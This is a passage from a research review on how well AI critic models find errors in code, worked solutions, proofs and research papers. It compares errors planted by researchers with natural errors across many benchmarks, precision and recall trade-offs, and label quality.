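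| Model size | Correct programs left alone: before training | After training on unit tests alone | After PreciseCoder training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion parameters | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

The PreciseCoder models improved without seeing any correct code in training. Models that made more precise edits to buggy code were also more likely to leave correct code alone. So a critic trained only on flawed texts need not learn to object to everything if its reward penalises unnecessary complaints.

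Other researchers mix examples without flaws into the training data. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training on 11,076 prompts, half with a correct program and half with a program that a mechanical rule had altered in one place. The model can declare the program correct or give an input on which it fails, and a computer checks the input. The model gets a reward of 0.3 for declaring any program correct, a larger reward for a valid failing input, and nothing for an invalid one. If the larger reward is 1, objecting has the higher expected reward only when the model has more than a 30% chance of giving a valid input. The researchers can adjust the rewards to control how readily the model objects, but they also reward it for declaring a buggy program correct when it can't find a failing input.

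Prompting alone may not solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often claim that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. However, some apparent false alarms in tests with planted errors may point to real flaws that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility in its own comparison of reviewers.

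OpenAI eventually gave precision priority over recall. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Its successor reviews changes to whole software projects, and it can read the rest of the project's code and run it. The authors do not say whether its training used planted bugs. They argue that developers will ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit is positive:

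benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A quibble that would save only 5 minutes is never worthwhile. An objection to a philosophical argument may take much longer to check than a comment on code, so a critic of arguments would have to be right more often to be worth reading.

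Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for critics that help train other models. These critics should catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms, because no developer has to read their output. CriticGPT's search step allowed this choice, but its human raters still had to deal with the false alarms.

By October 2025 the new reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This gives some indication of its precision on natural errors, although an author may accept a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. To estimate recall, the researchers tested whether the reviewer could find issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It found more of the known issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's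 coding model. This test, like the one on detected bugs in the CriticGPT study, covers only errors that people already knew about. Trębacz and colleagues point out that it can't show whether new complaints are correct.

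## Errors planted in step-by-step solutions

A short program can check every step of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem or simple puzzle. Unlike the tests of OpenAI's code critics, tests on these problems can therefore include natural errors that no reader has noticed. This lets researchers test whether a model that catches planted errors also catches the errors that models make on their own.

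### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* trained three small open models, versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, one version of each model trained only on correct worked solutions. The other trained on a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four errors planted at random places.

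Each planted error came with a correction. For example, the solution to 1,234 × 5,678 includes the sum 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The planter changes the result to 106,252, as if carrying an extra 1, then adds a line pointing out the mistake and another giving the correct sum. The training rewarded the model for predicting the two added lines but not the wrong one, so that it would learn to react to errors without learning to make them.

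To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers trained models on correct solutions, read through the mistakes these models made, and wrote rules to imitate them. Half of the errors planted in addition steps are wrong carries, and most of the others change one or two digits. In Sudoku, half are illegal moves and half fill a cell where more than one number was still possible.

The earlier check on 100 faulty multiplication solutions showed how closely the rules imitated real mistakes. The rules reproduced the model's exact wrong line at least once in 95% of cases for Qwen, 96% for Llama and 99% for Gemma. For 70% of Qwen's errors, a single draw from the rules had more than a 15% chance of matching exactly. The researchers didn't run this check on Sudoku.

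Each model was tested by giving it faulty solutions cut off right after the first wrong line and having it continue. It was counted as recognising the error if its next line announced a mistake, and as correcting it if the following line was right. Some of the errors came from the planting rules, while the natural ones came from an otherwise identical model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
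|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Recognition dropped sharply for every combination of model and task except Qwen on multiplication, where correction dropped sharply. The training also did little for final-answer accuracy, which rose by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication for all three models. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

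### Why realistic errors were not enough

These results suggest that getting the mix of error types right is not enough to make planted flaws work. In multiplication, the rules covered nearly all the natural errors, down to the exact digits, so much of the gap must come from differences in difficulty within each type of error. The same wrong sum was apparently harder to notice when a model had produced it by mistake than when it had been planted.

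The researchers attribute this to context, since each model tends to make particular errors in particular places. Suppose a model always gets the same 95 out of 100 sums right and the other 5 wrong. Planting errors at random puts 95% of them in sums the model gets right, so it can catch them by redoing the sum. The model's own errors are all in the other 5 sums, where redoing the sum gives the same wrong result. Its recall would be 95% on planted errors and zero on natural ones, even if the planted errors were exactly the wrong results that the model tends to produce.

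The check of the planting rules could not detect this problem because it started from a step that the model had got wrong and tested whether the rules could produce the same wrong line. In training, the planted errors fell at random steps, most of which a fairly accurate model would have got right.

Some of the models' behaviour fits this explanation. When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong line 25% of the time. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words did not significantly improve correction, so the wrong line probably remained their most likely output.

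Other evidence suggests that this isn't the full explanation. The researchers tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors, but these didn't help. They also included Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen recognised only 8% of the natural Sudoku errors. Qwen may have learned what the planted errors look like instead of how to check a move.

A model can also miss errors of a kind that it rarely makes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models on writing and checking advanced proofs, reports that GPT-5.5 made relatively few errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs. When it checked proofs, it accepted 112 invalid ones, and these two kinds of error accounted for nearly 90% of the errors it missed. A strong model's typical mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to what it will overlook in others' work.

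The arithmetic result is limited evidence about critics. The models were tiny by current standards and learned only by imitating corrected solutions. They were also continuing what looked like their own work, whereas a critic reads a finished text by someone else and may not share the author's weaknesses. CriticGPT was similar to the model whose code it reviewed, and training on inserted bugs still helped it find natural ones. But He and colleagues' small bug detectors, which read other people's code, also found a much smaller share of real bugs than of planted ones.

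Noticing an error and correcting it are partly separate abilities. Qwen noticed 78% of the natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. Earlier research on larger models found roughly the opposite weakness. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) collected reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 and recorded where the first logical mistake occurred. The models tested on it struggled to find the mistakes but could correct them when told where to look. A critic has to find errors, so a model's skill at correcting them is weak evidence of how good a critic it would be.

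### Physical reasoning

The loss was much smaller in *World Models in Words* (2026), a study of models that reason about pictures. Bourigault had models answer physics questions by writing a structured trace of the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer. The study includes 200 valid traces for simulated scenes, such as a block on a slope, and 16 damaged copies of each. Each copy has one planted error, such as a reversed force, a wrong unit, or swapped "before" and "after" states.

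Bourigault then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, to prefer the valid trace to the damaged one. The table shows how often it did so afterwards; guessing would give 50%.

| Errors in the rejected trace | Valid trace preferred |
|---|---|
| Planted, of types used in training | 84% |
| Planted, of types left out of training | 79% |
| Natural, made by the model before this training | 71% |

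After training, the model preferred the valid trace 79% of the time on new types of planted error and 71% of the time on natural errors. Guessing would give 50%, so its advantage over guessing was more than a quarter smaller on natural errors. Bourigault suggests that natural errors are harder because they can be ambiguous or spread over several steps. Before training, the figure for new types of planted error was 58%. There is no such figure for natural errors, so we can't tell how much the training helped with them.

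The model's own answers provide better evidence of training transfer. The share of its correct answers that came with a physically invalid trace fell from 42% before training to 25% afterwards. However, an automatic checker judged the traces, and in a human audit of 400 traces it caught only 78% of the faults. It also checks for much the same categories of error as those planted, so transfer to other errors could be weaker.

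The task was also easier than a critic's, because the model only had to prefer one of two traces, while a critic usually sees a single text and has to say what is wrong with it.

The project ranked seven models by how often their own traces were valid. It reports that the ranking was largely the same on simulated scenes and on two sets of outside images, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. Models that reason well about simulated scenes therefore also tend to reason well about other images. This isn't evidence of rank agreement between planted and natural errors, which would require ranking the models by how well they find each kind.

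### Planted and accidental errors in FindTheFlaws

Some collections include both planted and accidental errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of long solutions with expert notes on the errors. Models received a solution, judged whether it was correct or flawed, and described any error they found. A Claude model then compared each description with the expert's.

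The table gives the best score any model achieved on each dataset. The verdict score is F1 for recognising correct solutions, so it doesn't measure recall on flaws. The last column gives the share of flawed solutions, arguments or sentences for which the model identified the error the expert had recorded.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Verdict score | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exam questions) | Accidental errors by models | 0.94 | 80% |
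| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | Planted by experts | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA (questions that apply theorems) | Planted by a model | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 (arguments about whether code is correct) | Planted bugs in the code; faulty arguments by models | 0.97 | 77% |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Arguments that models wrote to order | 0.90–0.94 | 82–87% |

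The last two rows blur the distinction between planted and natural flaws. According to the extended 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, models were asked to write the CELS arguments for both answers to each question. An argument for the wrong answer has to contain an error somewhere, but nobody tells the model where to put it, and nobody knows where it is until an expert reads the argument.

The best model did better on the accidental medical errors than on the science errors planted by experts, but worse than on the ones planted by a model. The order might have been different if the accidental errors had come from another subject. The scoring also differed, because a model had to identify the first error in the solution for the two planted sets, but its description had to match the expert's for the medical set. The datasets therefore show only that neither planted nor accidental errors are always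 easier to find.

Critic models miss some planted errors because they don't know the right answer, which a reader of a philosophical argument never has. To estimate a rough upper limit on performance, Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and had it describe the first error. Even then, its description matched the one recorded by the solution's author 79% of the time on the science questions in GPQA Diamond Plus and 91% on Modified TheoremQA.

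Models also differed more in explaining errors than in judging whether there was one. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o could tell whether a solution contained an error about as well as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but it was worse at identifying the error. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this difference. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on both measures.

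The hardest set contains arguments whose verdict about a program is right but whose reasoning is wrong. For example, the code may be faulty, but not in the line identified as the fault. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, and the human comparison scored 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find in arguments with a wrong conclusion. Unreliable labels may also explain part of the difficulty, since the experts often disagreed about these arguments.

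Flawed solutions that still reach the correct answer are closer to bad philosophical arguments than most planted errors are. When the final answer to a mathematical problem is wrong, a critic can use that as a clue that the solution contains an error. Philosophers often criticise bad arguments for conclusions that may well be true, so they don't have that clue.

### Training verifiers of mathematical proofs

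Proofs are closer to philosophical arguments than sums are, because an invalid proof can have a true conclusion, so a checker has to follow the reasoning. Researchers have trained proof-checking models, usually called verifiers, on planted errors and on errors that models made in attempted proofs.

Planting a good error in a proof is difficult. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes asking a model to insert one specified mistake into a proof. The model often failed to follow the request, changed the theorem itself, or deleted five to ten lines arbitrarily. The arithmetic researchers also tried prompting models to plant errors, but the models often disclosed the mistake or made an implausible one.

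Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, deal with this by having the planting model criticise and revise its own work. They give the model a correct solution to a competition problem, a marking scheme that awards 0 to 7 points, and a target for each part of the scheme, such as full marks for one step and none for another. The model plants errors meant to earn exactly those marks, then criticises and revises the result until the errors fit the target in two successive checks. Experts who audited 50 of the results gave a mark within one point of the intended one about 83% of the time.

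They also had people plant errors by hand in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models graded these slightly less accurately than they graded a matching set with errors planted by a model. Their performance on the two sets correlated at 0.89, so model-planted errors may be an adequate substitute for hand-planted ones when comparing verifiers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, because its grades agreed with the reference marks much less on the model-planted set than on the hand-planted one.

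Ospanov and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on the model-planted errors. They measured agreement with the reference marks on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Before training, with solution and marking scheme | After | Before training, with neither | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
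| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

The training clearly helped when the verifier could compare the proof with a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, which a critic of philosophical arguments would not have, both models were still close to chance. The test proofs also had planted errors, so the gains in the first columns are not evidence that the training transfers to errors that were not planted.

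*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its faulty proofs from models' own failures. The researchers had several models prove competition problems, reword correct proofs, or fill in key steps that had been hidden. The last method is partway between planting errors and collecting natural ones, because the researchers choose where the gap is and the model makes its own mistake there. About 72% of the filled-in proofs in the training set were wrong. Yang and colleagues consider these errors harder to notice than those in the models' own attempts and closer to human mistakes.

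They kept a proof only if five judgements by three models agreed on whether it was valid, and then had people check samples. Requiring agreement probably removed many of the subtlest errors, since models are likely to disagree about those. They did not filter their test set this way.

The trained verifiers improved on their own test set and on two built by other researchers. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, gave correct verdicts 76.8% of the time on the verifiers' own set, up from 71.6%, and improved by 4.9 and 8.2 points on the others. It rejected about 57% of the invalid proofs in the verifiers' own set, up from about 44% before training. The gain shrank to between 1.5 and 3.3 points when the test proofs were in the style of a forum post, a textbook or a research article.

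Variety in the training errors mattered. When Yang and colleagues reduced the range of methods for producing proofs, accuracy fell to 69.9%, slightly below the untrained model's. The change also removed about two-thirds of the training examples, though the amount of training stayed the same, so reduced variety may not fully explain the drop.

Training on natural errors doesn't guarantee transfer either. Another verifier, OPC-R1-8B, was trained from the same base model on about 3,000 proofs written by models and labelled by people. It was right on 82.0% of proofs from the same collection, against 70.8% for the untrained model, but on Yang and colleagues' test set it scored 64.6%, 7 points below the untrained model. Both sets consist largely of natural errors, so a critic can become too specialised in one source of errors whether or not anyone planted them. A critic trained on planted errors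 may therefore do worse on natural ones partly because of a change of source that would also have hurt a critic trained on natural errors.

Separating the two effects would require training one copy of a base model on planted errors and another on the same number of natural errors, then testing both on natural errors from a third source. Suitable tests are starting to appear. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) scores verifiers against real errors that expert referees found in proofs. A verifier gets credit only for identifying the same specific defect, so it gets none for finding an error the referees missed.

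## Errors planted in research papers and experiment proposals

Scoring a proof verifier against the errors that referees reported works well only if referees find most of the errors. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their referees with planted errors, and the referees have missed most of them. Research papers are also harder to check than arithmetic or proofs, because no program can decide whether an experiment supports a claim.

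### Human referees

In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent 262 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The referees missed about two-thirds of the major ones. In the same year, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, and sent it to 420 referees. Those who replied commented on an average of two.

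In 2008, Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which they planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised controlled trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they removed the original authors' names from the reports and then invited 607 referees. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each report. They found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the report, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review. Short training courses raised these averages only slightly.

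In all three experiments, the average referee found between a quarter and a third of the major planted errors. This may understate how useful the referees were to editors. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so a referee who has found two has little reason to list the other seven. Journals also use several referees per paper. Three referees who each find 30% of the errors will together find 66% if they find them independently, but little more than 30% if they all notice the same obvious ones.

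These figures are a rough baseline for AI critics, but the comparison isn't fair. Referees fit reviews around their other work, while researchers often tell an AI critic to look for errors and let it make dozens of complaints.

### Building matched proposals

A referee may also report a flaw that nobody planted and get no credit for it. Ebadian and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their benchmark, Tampered ML, by having a model compare two versions of the same experiment proposal. Flaws in the original normally appear in both versions, so they give the model no reason to prefer either one.

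The source papers were ones that three leading machine-learning conferences had chosen for special presentation between 2024 and 2026. A language model scored each paper on six criteria, such as whether it had a testable hypothesis and at least two clearly described experiments. For each suitable paper, another model listed the facts about one important experiment, including its data, procedure, measurements and controls. It had to mark missing details as unspecified instead of guessing them. Several independent checkers voted on whether each list matched its paper, and again on whether the proposal written from the list matched the list.

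The planting model first wrote a plan for one flaw and then edited the proposal to introduce it. Planning the flaw separately helps ensure that the edit changes the method, not just the wording. Every edit changed less than 10% of the text. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, so a 2% edit changes about 20 words.

Each pair then had to pass the usual checks that a reader could detect the flaw from the text alone and that the wording did not give it away. The edited proposal also had to differ from the published experiment and from any other version of it in the same paper. The edit had to change the experiment enough that no single experiment fitted both proposals.

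The pipeline allowed one repair after a failed check and discarded the pair if it failed again. Ebadian and colleagues then removed pairs that a group of models could already solve, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. This filter was fairly mild, since three strong models all solved 963 of the remaining pairs.

Claude models did all the planting and automatic checking, which probably narrowed the range of flaws. Some flaws make an experiment change two things at once, so nobody could tell which caused the result. Others use a measurement that doesn't match the claim, or remove the situation in which the method being tested could help.

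### Noticing a flaw and giving it enough weight

Each model saw every pair twice, with the order of the proposals swapped, and was asked to choose the sounder proposal. The main score counts a pair as correct only if the model chose the original both times, so guessing would give 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and its Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs for which it answered in both orders. Fable 5 declined to answer the rest, and if those count as errors its score is 73.5%.

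The order of the proposals had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each answer counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs, nearly half the total, it chose the original in one order and the tampered version in the other. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

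When a model was right in only one order, it had usually found the flaw rather than guessed. Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind 8,781 such answers from 19 models. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw. In nearly all the others, it picked out the altered part of the proposal but gave a different explanation.

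The models' mistakes were therefore often about how much a flaw mattered. One tampered proposal left failures out of its win rate calculation. The model called the omission a warning sign when it saw the two proposals in one order, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the order was reversed. In other cases, models accepted the tampered proposal's justification, or criticised both versions without identifying which problem was decisive.

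Ebadian and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 pairs of proposals that at least one of three strong models had failed. Both models did better when told that one proposal in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, and naming the type of flaw brought the largest further gain. Nobody can give such hints about an ordinary text, so a test that tells a critic to expect a flaw probably overstates how well the critic will do in use.

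Because a critic usually sees only one version of a text, Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate the soundness of single proposals from 0 to 100, three times each, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. A model got a pair right if its average rating was higher for the original. Opus 5 did best, with 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. That score should be compared with the 86–88% it got when choosing between two proposals, with each order counted separately, and not with the 77.9%.

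Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it rated proposals alone than when it compared matched versions. Whether a model got a pair right in one test was only weakly correlated with whether it got that pair right in the other (0.17 to 0.26). Comparing matched versions may therefore require partly different skills from the critic's usual task, and is not just an easier form of it. Opus 5 still ranked at or near the top in both tests.

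### Wrong labels among the hardest items

Ebadian and colleagues also had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 items. The checkers first chose the sounder proposal without knowing which was the original, and explained their choice. They then learned the intended flaw and judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. They judged 166 items (79%) valid.

The sample deliberately included many items that strong models had failed. The table groups the items by how many of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) chose correctly in both orders.

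| Models that were right | Items in the benchmark | Items checked | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

Weighting each group by its share of the benchmark gives 86% valid overall, with a margin of error of about five points. If the same rates hold throughout, about 250 of the 1,858 items have a doubtful label. About 160 of these are among the 519 items that at most one of the three models solved, so 28% of the benchmark contains more than 60% of the doubtful labels.

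Wrong labels are most common among the items that look hardest, because a good model will often disagree with a wrong label and appear to have failed. Filtering for difficulty therefore raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a researcher plants 1,000 flaws and 50 of them are not really flaws. Strong models agree with the label on 80% of the 950 sound items and on 10% of the 50 bad ones. If the researcher discards every item on which the models agreed with the label, 190 sound items and 45 bad ones are left, and the share of wrong labels has risen from 5% to 19%.

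The effect also limits the highest possible score. If the proposals in 14% of Tampered ML items are about equally sound, a perfect judge would have to guess on those items and would be right in both orders a quarter of the time. It would score about 90%, so the gap between Opus 5 and a perfect judge may be closer to 12 points than 22. The hardest planted flaws also have the least reliable labels, which is a problem for training a critic on those flaws alone.

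When the checkers rejected an item, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but did not agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. They saw a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on assumptions the proposal left unstated. Readers of philosophy would disagree in much the same way about the false premise planted in Epicurus's argument.

Only one person checked each item in the audit, and that person knew that one of the proposals had been altered. Only 128 of the 210 items came from the final benchmark, and the rest came from a wider pool of papers that better matched the checkers' expertise. The 93% for the easiest group is based on 41 items, so the number of doubtful labels there could be considerably higher or lower.

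### Finding an error in a whole paper

A reader of a whole paper has to find the error before judging it. Xi and colleagues ended up with 713 planted errors, one per altered paper, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 448 and GPT-5 wrote 265. They had five models rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten included the right passage in only 39.1% of cases, and its top three in 19.2%. These models date from 2025, and a filter had removed the easy errors, so newer models might well do better on ordinary errors.

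When three flagged passages counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15.7% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 12.6%. When ten counted, Claude found 21.5% and Gemini found 19.8%. The ranking of critics therefore depends partly on how many complaints the user is willing to read.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* shows how strongly results can depend on the number of complaints a reviewing system makes. Its author, Paul Litvak, listed 62 categories of error that occur in experimental psychology and planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first errors were too easy to find, so he made some of them subtler, partly by deleting information. The table shows seven of the eleven systems he tested, including two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

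| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Complaints made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more complaints generally found more errors, but GPT-5.5 without reasoning made the most complaints and found the second-most errors. Litvak did not check whether the complaints that matched no planted error were correct, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.5 is a better critic than Opus 4.8 or only makes more complaints. Even the best system made about 51 complaints per paper to find seven of the ten errors.

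Different systems found different errors, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100, and adding the commercial tools raised this to 93. The eleven systems made 3,641 complaints in total, or about 364 per paper, although many were presumably duplicates.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. A careful referee would ask about these, because without them a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Omissions of this kind also occur naturally in many papers, and the deleted premise in Epicurus's argument is the same kind of flaw.

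The psychology results are somewhat uncertain because a language model decided which complaints matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. He also did not verify all 100 planted errors by hand. Wrong labels tend to be more common among hard items, so some of the errors that few systems found may not be errors at all. This is less of a concern for the seven omissions where journals expect authors to report the missing information.

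### Severity, instructions and false alarms

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made four copies of each preprint, left one clean, and planted four errors in each of the others: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a more general kind. For example, a subtle numerical error makes the abstract and the main text differ in the second decimal place, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total.

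The researchers tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs code to check calculations and reads the cited papers. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Systems generally found a larger share of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, but the three strongest still found 57–73% of the subtle ones.

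The instructions mattered nearly as much as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a single sentence requesting a referee report, and 37.3% when given a 978-line prompt describing what to check. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, improved from 28.8% to 61.0% with the longer prompt. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote 21 scripts to check calculations with the longer prompt and none with the short one.

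Earlier studies had found something similar. Liu and Shah planted errors by hand in 13 papers and found that GPT-4 was poor at finding them when reviewing the papers, but did better when told to look for errors. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted faulty reasoning in papers and had automatic systems write ordinary reviews of the sound and faulty versions. They found no significant difference in how much the two sets of reviews focused on soundness. Xi and colleagues point out that this method doesn't show whether a system can locate an error. The systems might well have found the faults if told to look for them.

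*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested two smaller systems trained specifically for reviewing. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, but it found only 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field it was trained on. This may be partly because the model is small, and because human referees' reviews may contain few precise descriptions of errors to learn from.

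To measure false alarms, a panel of models, using computer algebra and short programs, judged every definite complaint each system made about a clean copy as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The false-alarm rate is the share of these complaints judged false, not the share of sound papers that a system objected to. In astrophysics it was below 9% for every system except the two small ones. In machine learning it was between 11.5% and 22.7% for single models with the detailed prompt, and 4.0% for Skepthical.

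Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with about 3% of general complaints. Part of the difference may arise because general complaints, such as one about a weak control group, are harder for the panel to refute than mathematical ones, which computer algebra can disprove. The low false-alarm rates may be understated for the same reason, especially since a person checked the scoring of only one paper, and only for planted errors.

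### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers can also collect papers with known natural errors. SPOT (Son et al., 2025) contains 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. Son and colleagues started from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss errors in published papers, and people annotated the errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, and the other models scored close to zero.

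The 21.1% is not directly comparable to the 39.1% that GPT-5 scored on planted errors, because the two numbers come from different models, papers and scoring rules. The 6.1% precision is also hard to interpret, because a paper that needed a correction may have other errors that nobody reported.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and natural errors more directly by running the same four reviewing systems on both. The planted set started from 257 papers from five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro first mapped how the claims, evidence and methods in each paper support one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote passages at various distances from the paper's main claim so that they contradicted the original. For example, one paper showed that an image model could defend itself against manipulated pictures without outside help, and GPT-4.1 changed the passage to say that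 it could not. This produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction.

The natural set contained 211 withdrawn preprints whose authors had explained the withdrawal. A model judged whether each system's review raised the same problem the authors gave, and then, more leniently, whether it raised a similar one.

| System | Raised a similar problem | Raised the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| MLR (Teo and colleagues' own) | 26.1% | 16.1% |
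| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

All four systems did worse on the natural errors than on the planted ones, so level agreement failed. MLR found more than 70% of the planted contradictions of a paper's main claim, about four times as many as the next best system, but at most 26% of the errors that led to the withdrawals. Teo and colleagues think planted contradictions may be easier to find because of how a model writes them. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% did not flow properly from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

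Other differences could also explain much of the drop. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine-learning papers. The authors' reasons for withdrawing were often vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. In its review, MLR criticized the paper for not establishing Lemma 9 convincingly, but the strict judge did not accept this as the same problem.

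### Whether planted and natural errors rank critics alike

Teo and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether systems rank the same on planted and natural errors in research papers. MLR came first on both, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because MLR would come first on natural errors one time in four by chance if the four systems were equally good at finding them. MLR also ran on a Claude model while the other three ran on OpenAI models, and LLM-Review improved considerably on planted errors when given the same Claude model. The underlying model may therefore explain much of MLR's lead on both sets.

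The order of the other systems on the natural errors depends on the scoring rule. AgentReview beats AI Reviewer if a similar problem counts as a match, but loses if only the same problem does. Until somebody decides which rule is right, we can't tell whether a planted benchmark ranks these two systems in the same order as the natural errors do.

Trials on real submissions have not produced a ranking of these systems so far either. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave authors AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026, and two economics societies have arranged to use Refine.ink for papers submitted to their journals. Teo and colleagues had researchers submit their own manuscripts to MLR and mark each comment with approval, disapproval or neither. The researchers disagreed most with the comments that reported weaknesses. These ratings give some indication of precision, although researchers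 are not impartial judges of criticism of their own work. The ratings do not measure recall, because that would require the researchers to know about errors that MLR missed.

But rank agreement is easier to test than level agreement, because it doesn't require a full list of the errors. Suppose two critics read the same papers, and experts confirm 60 of one critic's complaints and 95 of the other's. If each critic's confirmed complaints are all about different flaws, the second critic has the higher recall, no matter how many flaws both missed.

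The clean copies in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* allow a rough version of this test. The table gives the results for three systems on the machine-learning papers.

| System | Planted errors found | Complaints about clean copies | Of these, judged false | Remaining complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 81.1% | 69 | 9 | 60 |
| Skepthical | 76.7% | 99 | 4 | 95 |
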